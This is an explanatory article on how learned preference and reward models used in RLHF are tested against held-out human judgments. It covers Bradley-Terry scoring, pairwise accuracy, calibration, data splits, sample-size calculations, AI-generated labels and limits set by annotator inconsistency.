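# Validating learned preference models against held-out human judgments

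## What a preference model predicts and what it means to test it

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options people will prefer. Researchers fit it to judgments people have already made, then use it where asking people again would be too slow or expensive. Economists and market researchers have built such models for decades to forecast demand for products and transport. In artificial intelligence, the best-known kind is the reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. Developers use the scores to select among responses or to train a language model to produce responses that score higher. This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

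A preference model is useful only if its scores agree with what people prefer, so developers test it on human judgments not used in training. Those judgments usually concern the same kind of question as the training data. How much the test shows depends on what the developer wants the model to predict.

### From one choice to a score

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, Lambert asks two language models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A is in tidy rhymed couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. Poem B is looser and plays on the popular belief that goldfish have a three-second memory. A task like this has no answer key, so a developer who wants better poems can only show both to a person, called an annotator, and ask which is better. Suppose the annotator picks A.

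Her answer enters the dataset as a triple of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, without her reasons or the strength of her preference. The label records only that she put A above B, so A may still be a poor poem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels as ground truth, because annotators judge under particular instructions and time pressure, and may favour a response for being long or sounding confident.

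To turn thousands of these triples into scores, the developer takes a language model and adds a small final layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into one number, r. What remains is to connect r to the choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. It assigns each item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. A team of strength 3 thus beats a team of strength 1 three times in four. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the form that reward models use: write each strength as exp(r), divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)), and the result is

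P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the model gives poem A a score of 2.4 and poem B a score of 1.4. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become more probable under this formula. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

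loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

and the developer minimises its average over the whole dataset. With the scores above, the annotator's choice of A costs 0.31 (in natural logarithms). Had she picked B, the cost would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other, unless other pairs pulled the opposite way.

The same network scores every response, so a change that raises poem A's score also raises the scores of similar responses. This lets the model score text that nobody has compared. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same formula. One such leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot, and needed to estimate only a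 strength for each chatbot. A response in a reward-model dataset typically appears in a single comparison, and the responses the model will later need to score are not in the dataset.

Suppose a new request asks for a short poem about a patient snail, and the model scores two new poems 0.9 and −0.1. The difference is again 1, so the model again predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring poem. An annotator who has never seen the scores then picks one, and the developer checks whether she chose the higher-scoring poem.

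### What the score means

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The added constant could also vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. The goldfish poem's score of 2.4 and the snail poem's 0.9 therefore don't show that the goldfish poem is better, since the two poems answer different prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility.

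The fitted model captures the choice probabilities behind its data, which are narrower than "what people value". In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data instead of assuming that true scores exist. For any prompt and pair of responses, the choice probability is the probability that the process that generated the data yields a given response as the winner. They prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the choice probabilities, averaged over the pairs that occur in the data. If some set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities exactly, and the network can represent those scores, the best fit recovers the choice probabilities.

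Sometimes no set of scores reproduces people's choice probabilities exactly. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to a third poem, C, 73% of the time. Each score difference is then 1, so A scores 2 points above C and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time. If people actually lean towards C, no scores can fit all three preferences, and training finds a compromise between them. Whether or not an exact fit exists, the model approximates a set of choice probabilities, which include any effects of the question's wording or the screen layout.

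### Fitting ratings instead

A developer can also ask annotators to grade each poem separately and train the model to predict the grade, which is called regression on ratings. If the annotator gives poem A a 4 and the model predicts 3.4, the loss is the squared error, 0.36. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) does this with ratings from 1 to 7, first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses five-point ratings of several qualities, including helpfulness and correctness.

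The two losses penalise different mistakes. If two responses are rated 4 and 3 and a model predicts 4.4 and 3.4, regression penalises both errors, while the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as it would be for scores of 4 and 3, because the gap is the same. If both responses are rated 3, regression pulls their predicted scores together. But an annotator who has to choose may still prefer one, as Wang and colleagues point out, and a Bradley-Terry model would learn from that choice to pull the scores apart. Both models return one number per response and could be used in the same training pipeline, but one summarises how annotators rate responses and the other summarises which responses they choose.

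### Response formats

A question's response format (psychologists say "response mode") is the kind of answer it calls for. Most work on language models uses choice or rating. Research on human decisions has made heavy use of other formats.

| Format | Question about the goldfish poems | What the answer records | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which of these two is better? | The direction of the preference | Its strength, and whether either poem is any good |
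| Rating | How good is this one, from 1 to 7? | A level for each poem | Differences smaller than one step on the scale |
| Ranking | Put these four poems in order. | The order of the whole set | The size of the gaps, and the overall level |
| Matching or pricing | How much would you pay to have A instead of B? | A size, in a unit such as money | The quality of either poem taken alone |

Some interfaces let annotators call a tie. Bansal and colleagues allow the answer "equal" but drop those pairs before training, because the Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner. Wang and colleagues offer no tie, in the hope that annotators will look harder at small differences. Their annotators mark one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or indicate that neither is valid. In his textbook, Lambert describes a similar eight-point scale in early work at the AI company Anthropic,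 and notes that developers commonly reduce such grades to a winner and a loser for training. This discards most of the extra information from the finer scale. Wang and colleagues try to keep it, in one variant by multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade.

Ratings bring a difficulty of their own, which is that one annotator's 4 may be another's 5. Rankings avoid it, and a ranking of four poems also yields six pairs for the Bradley-Terry loss. (Papers on language models often write "ranking" for a simple choice between two responses. Here the word means ordering a larger set.)

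In matching, a person adjusts one quantity until two options seem equally good. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012, reprinting work from 1988) give the example of a person who considers a 10% chance of winning $2,500 and names the probability of winning $750 that she would find equally attractive. Pricing is matching where the adjustable quantity is money. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) apply pricing to AI responses by asking annotators what they would pay to swap one response for another, though no money changes hands. They fit the model so that the score difference matches the stated amount, again by squared error.

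Their case for doing so illustrates that choices don't record how much better one response is than another. One pair of responses differs only in an obvious spelling mistake. In another pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the choices assigns both a similar, large score difference. That difference reflects how reliably people choose, and they can choose just as reliably when little is at stake as when lives are. Asking annotators for a price could separate the two pairs, but they would have to put a monetary value on something they may never have thought of in money.

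### Three questions a test can ask

Testing begins with held-out data, which are judgments the developer sets aside before training. A large network can fit its training pairs closely by learning quirks specific to those pairs, so success on them is little evidence that it can predict new judgments. Wang and colleagues, for example, split 7,118 preference pairs into 6,766 for training and 352 for validation. Annotators followed the same instructions and used the same graded scale for both sets.

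Same-format validation uses such data to test whether the model predicts new answers to the same question. For the snail poems, the developer would collect another answer to "which is better?" and compare it with the scores. The developer can count how often the preferred response has the higher score (pairwise accuracy), or check whether responses given a 73% chance of being preferred are preferred about 73% of the time (calibration).

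Cross-format validation tests whether the model predicts answers to a different question about the same options. The developer might have people rate each snail poem alone, or put a price on swapping one for the other, and then check whether the poem with the higher score also gets the higher rating or the positive price. A Bradley-Terry model doesn't predict the rating itself. Converting a score difference of 1 into "half a point on a seven-point scale" would take an extra fitting step, so the natural comparison is between how the scores and the human judgments order the poems. The order is enough for many uses. Sun and colleagues note that a developer who wants the best response from a batch only needs the scores to be in the right order.

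The target judgment is the one the developer cared about from the start, and it depends on the use. If a father asked for the goldfish poem to read to his daughter, the target may be which poem he would keep after reading both aloud. A paid annotator, who compares the two texts on a screen under written guidelines, stands in for him, and the model stands in for the annotator. Lambert lists as an open question whether labels from such workplaces carry over to end users, and calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

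A model can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another. It might predict choices very well and ratings poorly. It might also predict single choices, which are noisy, only moderately well and still rank responses in the order users would settle on after more time with them. Both cases are mathematically consistent with the Bradley-Terry model.

### The assumption that connects them

Developers who report only same-format accuracy are usually interested in more than the next click in the same interface. Drawing broader conclusions from that accuracy assumes what decision theorists call procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking for a preference yield the same order of options. Tversky and colleagues compare it to weighing. Comparing two objects on a pan balance gives the same order as weighing each one separately, because each object has a definite mass before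 anyone weighs it. The classical theory of preference likewise assumes that people already have a definite order of preferences, which any sound method will reveal.

Suppose someone says that a 40% chance of $750 matches the long shot at $2,500. Under procedure invariance, she should choose a 50% chance of $750 over the long shot, and the long shot over a 30% chance of $750. Her matching answer already determines these choices, so there is no need to offer them to her.

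The same reasoning would spare the developer most of the work of validation. If choices, ratings and prices all reveal one order, then a model that predicts the order in new choices also predicts it in ratings and prices, apart from noise. If the target judgment also reveals that order, the model predicts this judgment too. This last step requires more than procedure invariance, because the father and the annotator are different people with different information, and a difference between them could make the prediction fail even if each answered consistently across formats. The assumption also covers only order, so it doesn't support reading a score difference as an amount of value.

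Procedure invariance does not always hold. Psychologists have long known that people's answers change systematically with the method of asking, as Tversky wrote in a report on his own research. A test that uses the same format as the training data cannot detect this problem, because the training and held-out judgments are answers to the same question.

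## Tests on held-out comparisons

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response the person chose.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a definition that also covers equal scores. A comparison counts as 1 if the chosen response has the higher score, 0 if the rejected response does, and ½ if the scores are equal:

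accuracy = (correctly ordered + ½ × equal) / all comparisons

When ties count as half correct, a model that orders 340 of 500 comparisons correctly, reverses 120 and gives equal scores in 40 has an accuracy of (340 + 20)/500, or 72%. A model that gives every response the same score then gets 50%, the same as random guessing. Without half credit, it would get 0%, or 100% if the developer counted "at least as high" as a success. A network that outputs long decimals rarely produces an exact tie, but a language model that grades responses from 1 to 10 will produce many.

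### Same accuracy, different confidence

Accuracy measures only how well a model orders responses, so it can be high even when the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula derives from the score gaps are far off.

Log loss can distinguish between models that favour the right response equally often. It is the training loss from the previous section, averaged over held-out comparisons, so the loss on each comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 comparisons and each favours the right response in 72. The first always gives the response it favours a 72% probability, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.94. The second always gives 98%, a gap of 3.9. The first model's loss is 0.33 on each of its 72 successes and 1.27 on each of its 28 failures, an average of 0.59. The second model's loss is only 0.02 on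 a success but 3.91 on a failure, an average of 1.11. The second model is so overconfident that its log loss is worse than the 0.69 average of a model that always answers 50%.

The second model is also badly calibrated. To check calibration, a developer groups comparisons by predicted probability and measures how often people chose the response the model favoured in each group. The second model predicted 98%, but people chose the favoured response 72% of the time, a gap of 26 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across groups, weighted by group size, and it is 0.26 for the second model and zero for the first. Dividing the second model's scores by about four would fix its calibration without changing its accuracy, because the order of the scores stays the same. The developer should choose the divisor using comparisons that are not in the final test. Accuracy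 still has to be checked separately, since a model that gives every response a 50% chance can be perfectly calibrated but is useless for predicting which response people will choose.

Overconfidence does little harm if the developer only wants the best response from a batch, but it matters when someone treats the gaps between scores as strengths of preference. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the gaps this way to rank language models. It converts reward-model scores into preference probabilities and fits a second model to them, with an expected calibration error of only 0.01 to 0.03 on held-out pairs. That error is measured against the reward model's own probabilities, so it shows that the second model reproduces them well. It does not measure whether people would choose a response 70% of the time when the predicted probability is 70%.

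### What to hold out

The simplest way to split a dataset is to draw comparisons at random. Suppose an annotator ranked four poems about goldfish, which yields six pairs, and the draw puts five pairs in the training set and one in the test set. If the model was trained on A beating B and B beating C, it can correctly predict that A beats C from what it learned about those three poems. The test therefore mostly measures how well the model predicts missing comparisons between responses that were already in its training set.

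Duplicates cause the same problem in large collections. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open reward models on 26 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. They kept only one copy of any pair with the same conversation, chosen response and rejected response. That rule alone would keep two pairs that share a prompt and only one response, so they also removed training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a prompt in one of their benchmarks.

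Splitting by prompt puts every response to the goldfish request in the same set, either training or test. The model then has to score responses to requests it did not train on, as it will in use, so this split is roughly the minimum a developer should do. A reworded request for "a cheerful goldfish poem" can still end up in the other set unless the developer groups close variants together.

Splitting the data by prompt leaves the same annotators in the training and held-out sets. If one of them judged most of the poetry and likes rhyme, the model can learn that people prefer rhymed poems, and her held-out judgments will confirm it. Holding out annotators tests whether the learned preferences extend to other people. This matters most when there are few annotators. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper, made the human labels for Skywork-Reward-V2's training pipeline,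 so high accuracy on further labels from the same people could partly reflect the team's shared habits.

Leakage can also occur when the same language models wrote responses in both the training and held-out sets. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to legal questions from about 30 models. Strong closed-source models wrote a larger share of the preferred answers, and medium-sized models appeared more often among the rejected ones. A reward model could do better than chance on such data by recognising the style of the stronger models. Holding out all responses from some models removes that shortcut. It also resembles RLHF, where the reward model scores output from a language model that keeps changing during training.

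The last common option is to split by date, training on older judgments and testing on newer ones. This tests whether the model keeps working as topics and response styles change. A random split lets the model train on judgments made after those it must predict, so it may have already seen the new topics and styles. The annotators and the models writing the responses often differ between the older and newer data too, so when accuracy drops, the developer may not know which change was responsible.

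The choice of test data can change which of two models looks better. Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language models and trained on the same pairs. One has the added scoring layer described in the previous section, and the other derives its score from the probability the language model assigns to the response. Models with the scoring layer usually did better on the ordinary test set and on versions with paraphrased or translated responses, but the other kind did as well or better on mathematics and code. A developer who had run only the ordinary test would have picked the scoring layer, which might have been the worse choice for code. The training labels were AI-generated, so the experiment is evidence about generalisation, not about agreement with people.

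### Ties and close pairs

When annotators mark a comparison as a tie, the model has no right answer to match. A developer can give the model half credit regardless of its scores, or drop the comparison from the test set. Most of the work in this section drops ties.

Dropping ties raises the measured accuracy, and so does dropping pairs that people found hard to decide. Suppose a test set has 1,000 comparisons. In 700 of them people clearly prefer one response, and the model gets 80% right. Another 200 are close, and it gets 55% right. The last 100 are ties and earn half credit. The accuracy is (560 + 110 + 50)/1,000, or 72%. The same model gets 670/900, or 74%, without the ties, and 80% without the close pairs as well.

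Agreement between labellers also rises when ties are excluded. Huang and colleagues had annotators check a sample of their legal pairs blind, then measured how often annotators agreed with each other and with the automatic labels. Both rates were near 80% with ties included and between 84% and 86% without them.

Leaving close pairs out of training data makes sense because an arbitrary label teaches the model little, but a test set should include them if the model will have to rank close pairs in use. Best-of-n selection, in which a developer generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, produces many close pairs because one language model wrote all the candidates. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer reports the share of comparisons removed and the rule for removing them.

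### How many comparisons are enough

Held-out comparisons are a sample, so accuracy carries sampling error. For an accuracy p on n independent comparisons, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model agrees with human judgments on 72% of 500 comparisons, the margin of error is 3.9 points, giving an interval from 68% to 76%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. This calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is optimistic. Six pairs from one prompt carry less information than six from different prompts, and a developer can allow for this by resampling whole prompts when estimating the margin.

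Suppose a second model gets 75% on the same 500 comparisons. Its interval runs from 71% to 79% and overlaps the first model's, but the test may still separate the two, because both were scored on the same items and most items are easy or hard for both. McNemar's test, the standard paired test, ignores the comparisons that both models got right or both got wrong. Suppose the models differ on 45 comparisons, with the second right on 30 and the first on 15. If they were equally good, each would be expected to be right on about half of these, and a split this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. If they instead differed on 135, by 75 to 60, the accuracies would still be 75% and 72%, but a gap that large would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time. To run this test, a reader needs the results item by item, or at least the count of disagreements.

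A related question arises when people compare two language models directly. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, asks how many decisive judgments, with ties discarded, are needed to detect that people prefer one system. If people choose the better system with probability ½ + δ, the answer is roughly

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

This is the standard formula for testing a share against one half, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The constant is (1.96 + 1.28)²/4. In Lee's worked example, 56% of 50 pilot judgments favour one system, so δ is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 judgments. The pilot's 95% interval runs from 42% to 70%, so 731 is a rough planning figure at best.

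Many real comparisons are too close to settle with the number of judgments typically collected. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbot answers, 17.6% of the well-sampled system pairs were within 10 points of an even split. The share was 14.2% in a dataset of generated images and 41% on a platform for generated code. Lee also proves that changing how judgments are divided among types of prompt cannot help much when the difference between systems is spread thinly over all of them. The proposed remedy is to use curated prompts, since preferences vary less from one to the next. The evidence for this is mixed, because the curated benchmark in the study, MT-Bench, had slightly smaller margins than Chatbot Arena both at the median and among the closest pairs. A safer conclusion is that failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two systems are equally good.

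Lee writes about language models, but the formula also applies to the paired test of reward models, which likewise compares a share with one half. Suppose two reward models differ by 2 points in accuracy and disagree on 20% of comparisons. The better model alone is right on 11% of all comparisons and the other alone on 9%, so the better model wins 55% of the disagreements and δ is 0.05. Detecting this difference reliably takes about 1,050 disagreements, and therefore more than 5,000 comparisons. Few of the test sets below are close to that size.

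### Recent accuracies against human choices

Liu and colleagues measured how often their three reward models agreed with human judgments on an internal held-out set. Agreement was 71.0% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 75.6% for the model with 4 billion, and 81.2% for the model with 8 billion. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two general-purpose language models used as judges, reached 74.3% and 72.1%. The paper gives no sample size for these results. With 500 comparisons, the order of the four lower figures would be uncertain, but the largest reward model's lead would be fairly secure.

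Li and colleagues tested two reward models on votes from LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, using only comparisons with a winner. One is LMArena's own model, trained on more than five million human preference pairs. The other is a public Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, built on a different language model from the one that reached 81.2%. The 95% margins in the table are calculated from the sample sizes they report.

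| Domain | Comparisons | LMArena's model | Public Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% ± 6.2 | 57.3% ± 6.9 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% ± 5.9 | 70.8% ± 8.1 |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% ± 6.3 | 65.5% ± 6.6 |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% ± 4.4 | 59.6% ± 5.0 |

LMArena's model is ahead in every domain, and in three of them the lead is too large to be chance. In coding, it was right on about 144 comparisons and the Skywork model on about 112. The worst case for a paired test is that the Skywork model was right on every comparison LMArena's model got wrong. Even then, the disagreements would split 83 to 51 in favor of LMArena's model, which is very unlikely if the two are equally good. The same is true of the leads in mathematics and everyday requests. In other expert knowledge, the lead is smaller, about 143 to 131, and is convincing only if the models disagreed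 on fewer than about 38 of the 200 comparisons.

The lead does not prove that LMArena's model is better at predicting human preferences in general. LMArena's visitors supplied the test votes, so its model probably learned from similar people using a similar interface. The Skywork annotators, by contrast, could search the web and consult language models, followed guidelines written for each item, and discarded pairs they could not decide. If the internal held-out set went through the same process, the 81.2% measures agreement with researched judgments on fairly clear cases. A visitor's vote on Chatbot Arena is a different kind of human judgment, although both record a choice between two responses.

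Accuracy can also differ between samples of votes from the same site. Liu and colleagues report 70.6% for the public Skywork model on PPE Preference, a set of about 16,000 human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena. Across all 891 comparisons in the table, the model's accuracy is about 62%, with a margin of 3 points. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large. Li and colleagues selected their prompts by domain and drew many from a collection of expert questions, which may explain some of it. Each accuracy figure is therefore specific to a particular mix of prompts, responses and judges. The figures also shouldn't be compared with a target of 100%, because people's own inconsistency keeps the achievable accuracy below that.

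### When an AI judge supplies the labels

The same public Skywork model gets 78.1% on LegalRewardBench and 93.7% on RewardBench, an older, widely used set of 2,985 test pairs. Both sets differ from the Arena votes in subject and difficulty, so the higher scores alone don't show that the Arena labels caused the lower score there. But the labels also come from different sources. RewardBench's pairs were built by partly automatic methods and then checked by hand. For LegalRewardBench, written rules or an AI model scored each answer, depending on the task.

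Accuracy on AI-made labels measures agreement with the AI judge. Using it as evidence about people requires knowing how often the judge agrees with them. Liu and colleagues had language models relabel pairs that people had already judged, without human examples to guide them. The new labels matched the human ones on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective pairs. If a reward model agrees with such a judge on 90% of objective pairs, its agreement with people could be as low as 65%, if all its departures from the judge are mistakes, or as high as 85%, if they all correct the judge. The reward model may well share the judge's errors, since much public training data has AI-made labels.

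A human check improves a benchmark with automatic labels but doesn't turn it into human validation. In LegalRewardBench, an annotator reviewed each pair against a scoring guide, and the pair stayed only if the annotator agreed with the automatic label. Annotators could therefore remove a pair but not reverse its label. If people agreed with the automatic judge on 800 of 1,000 pairs, the benchmark would keep only those 800, and a reward model that copied the judge would score 100% on them. On the original 1,000, it would agree with people 80% of the time.

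The human check on test labels can be loose. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares long research reports using scores from two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. Human reviewers removed only the cases where their assessment diverged completely from the AI's. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from the same model family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had the highest average among the 19 models tested. It may be a good judge of reports, or it may share Gemini 2.5 Pro's biases, and accuracy on these labels can't distinguish between the two explanations.

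These benchmarks are useful when an answer's correctness doesn't depend on people's opinions, as with a legal question that a statute settles. For such questions, expert checks of factual detail may even be a better guide than a casual vote. But testing a claim about human preferences requires labels that record what people chose, including cases where an AI judge would have chosen differently.

### The question stays the same

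Even a large test with human labels, a strict split and a paired analysis can favour a reward model that has learned a bias shared by the training and held-out labels, and better sampling does not remove this limit. Suppose people who see two poems side by side tend to pick the longer one, though they would grade it no higher if they read each poem alone. This tendency appears in both the training and held-out choices, even when the held-out choices come from later dates and involve new prompts, annotators and language models. A reward model that learns to favour length will therefore score higher on the test than one that doesn't.

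The model does predict those choices more accurately, but part of what it predicts is a format component, a systematic effect of the side-by-side question that would be absent from other formats. Testing on more comparisons of the same kind would only measure more precisely how well the model predicts answers to that question.

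## How far people agree with themselves and with each other

A reward model that matches 72% of held-out choices may be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how consistent the annotators are. If they would give the same answers every time, the model is wrong on 28 of every 100 comparisons. If they often contradict themselves, some of those 28 mismatches are the annotators' slips, which no model could have predicted. A developer can measure this consistency by asking the same person the same question twice. The share of repeated questions that get the same answer, called the retest agreement, limits how accurate any model can be on those labels. This limit is called the human ceiling.

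### From repeated answers to a ceiling

Political scientists have measured retest agreement for choices that resemble an annotator's. In a conjoint survey, a respondent chooses between two profiles, such as candidates for office, with randomly drawn attributes. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, ran 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents and repeated eight published studies from scratch. When respondents saw an identical task again moments later, they chose the same profile only about 75% of the time. Even highly attentive respondents were inconsistent, so screening out careless ones would not solve the problem.

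To model this, Clayton and colleagues suppose that each respondent does prefer one of the profiles but sometimes reports the other. Call the probability of such a reversal e, and suppose that it is the same for every question and independent between the two occasions. The two answers agree if both are right or both are reversed:

retest agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If agreement is 0.75, the chance that a person misreports their preference is e = (1 − √(2 × 0.75 − 1))/2, or about 0.146. A model that predicted everyone's preferences perfectly would match their recorded answers 1 − e of the time, so the ceiling on accuracy is about 85%.

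The same reasoning converts an observed accuracy into accuracy against the underlying preferences, A. The model matches a recorded answer if it is right and the person reported correctly, or if it is wrong and the person reversed the answer:

A_obs = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

A = (A_obs − e)/(1 − 2e)

An observed accuracy of 72% becomes (0.72 − 0.146)/0.707, or about 81%. An observed 85% becomes 100%, and guessing stays at 50%. Clayton and colleagues use this algebra to correct the share of respondents who choose an option, but it also works for a model's accuracy. One repeated task in the survey is enough to make the correction, according to R-universe's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a page for the accompanying software. The corrected figure is less precise, because dividing by 0.707 also increases the sampling error. On 500 comparisons, a margin of error of 3.9 points becomes 5.6, even if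 the developer knows e exactly.

### When reversals are not equally likely

The assumption of a single e is doubtful, because people should contradict themselves more often on close calls. Suppose annotators are perfectly consistent on half the comparisons and choose at random on the other half. Retest agreement is again 75%, but the ceiling is now 75%, since no model can do better than 50% on the random choices. A model with an observed accuracy of 72% would then be right on 94% of the pairs where people have a preference, instead of the 81% that the formula gives. A retest agreement of 75% is compatible with any ceiling from 75% to 85%, depending on how unevenly the reversals are spread across comparisons.

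*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) found that people reverse their answers much more often on some questions than on others. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions of 60 questions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of the two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants departed from their own usual answer 1% of the time or less on three pairs that almost everyone decides the same way, and 12% to 14% of the time on three pairs that divide people. Across both studies, the reported rate for controversial pairs was about 10–18%.

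These figures are not retest disagreement, because someone who gives her usual answer 87% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). Some participants were far more consistent than others, which raises average retest agreement to roughly 80% for the controversial pairs. That is not far above the 75% in the conjoint surveys, though the controversial pairs were repeated days apart and the conjoint questions moments apart.

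Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and when asked to confirm a decision, they went back less than 2% of the time. Reversals were more common when a participant's other answers implied that she gave the two patients similar priority, as one would expect if people have real preferences that are sometimes nearly balanced.

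Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate preference model to each participant's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Models fitted to a simulated participant who followed fixed rules without error agreed on 89%. More than half of the disagreement could therefore come from fitting models to so few answers, and human inconsistency may account for much of the rest.

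The independence assumption can fail too. A respondent who remembers her first answer may repeat it, which makes e look too small. The model may also make the same mistakes as the annotators. If tired annotators start choosing longer responses and the model also favours them, the two will agree on wrong answers more often than the formula allows, and the corrected accuracy will be too high.

A deeper objection is that there may be no hidden answer to recover. In a random utility model, the appeal of each option varies from moment to moment, and people correctly report whichever appeals more at the time. Clayton and colleagues accept that researchers should avoid their correction if this is the only reason answers vary. They think it rarely is, because people's choices often violate expected utility theory and respondents described the profiles as only subtly different. The second point is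 weak evidence, since subtle differences would also make answers vary under random utility. The objection matters here because the Bradley-Terry model is usually read as a random utility model. A developer who wants to predict how often people will pick each response should use the uncorrected choices, while the correction suits one who wants to know which response a person would pick most often.

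### Answers without an opinion behind them

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions even when they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. They call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for them in two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, because the content gave annotators no plausible basis for a stable view. This share does not apply to ratings in general, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency.

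In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent half of annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The formula above does not fit these data because it assumes symmetric reversals, which would make a majority less certain without favouring either side. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not remove the bias.

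However, the filtered labels may not be better. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may look reliable partly because the scale ends at 100. Filtering could then remove the real views of lenient raters along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Ceilings from a panel

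Few preference datasets ask anyone the same question twice. More often, several people judge each pair once, and researchers estimate a ceiling from how often those people agree with each other. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The panels were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%.

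The first ceiling, 0.741, is supposed to be the accuracy of one designer at predicting the majority of the other four. But the calculation divides the larger vote count by five, which leaves the designer's own vote in the majority she is predicting. Removing her vote lowers the expected score for a 3–2 split from 0.6 to 0.3. If she is one of the three, the other four are tied 2–2 and she earns half credit. If she is one of the two, the others are 3–1 against her and she earns nothing. Her expected score is therefore 3/5 × ½, or 0.3.

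| Panel's vote | Share of pairs | Score under the published formula | Score with the designer left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.741 | 0.602 |

If ties are dropped instead of earning half credit, the figure is 0.64. The best model trained on these data had an accuracy of 0.611. Zhu and colleagues describe this as about 13 points below a single human, but the model is roughly level with one by either corrected figure. The comparison is inexact because the model's target was the majority of all five designers. The model also does much worse than a designer on unanimous pairs, which are the clearest cases. Every designer agrees with the other four on these pairs by definition, but the model was right only 65% of the time.

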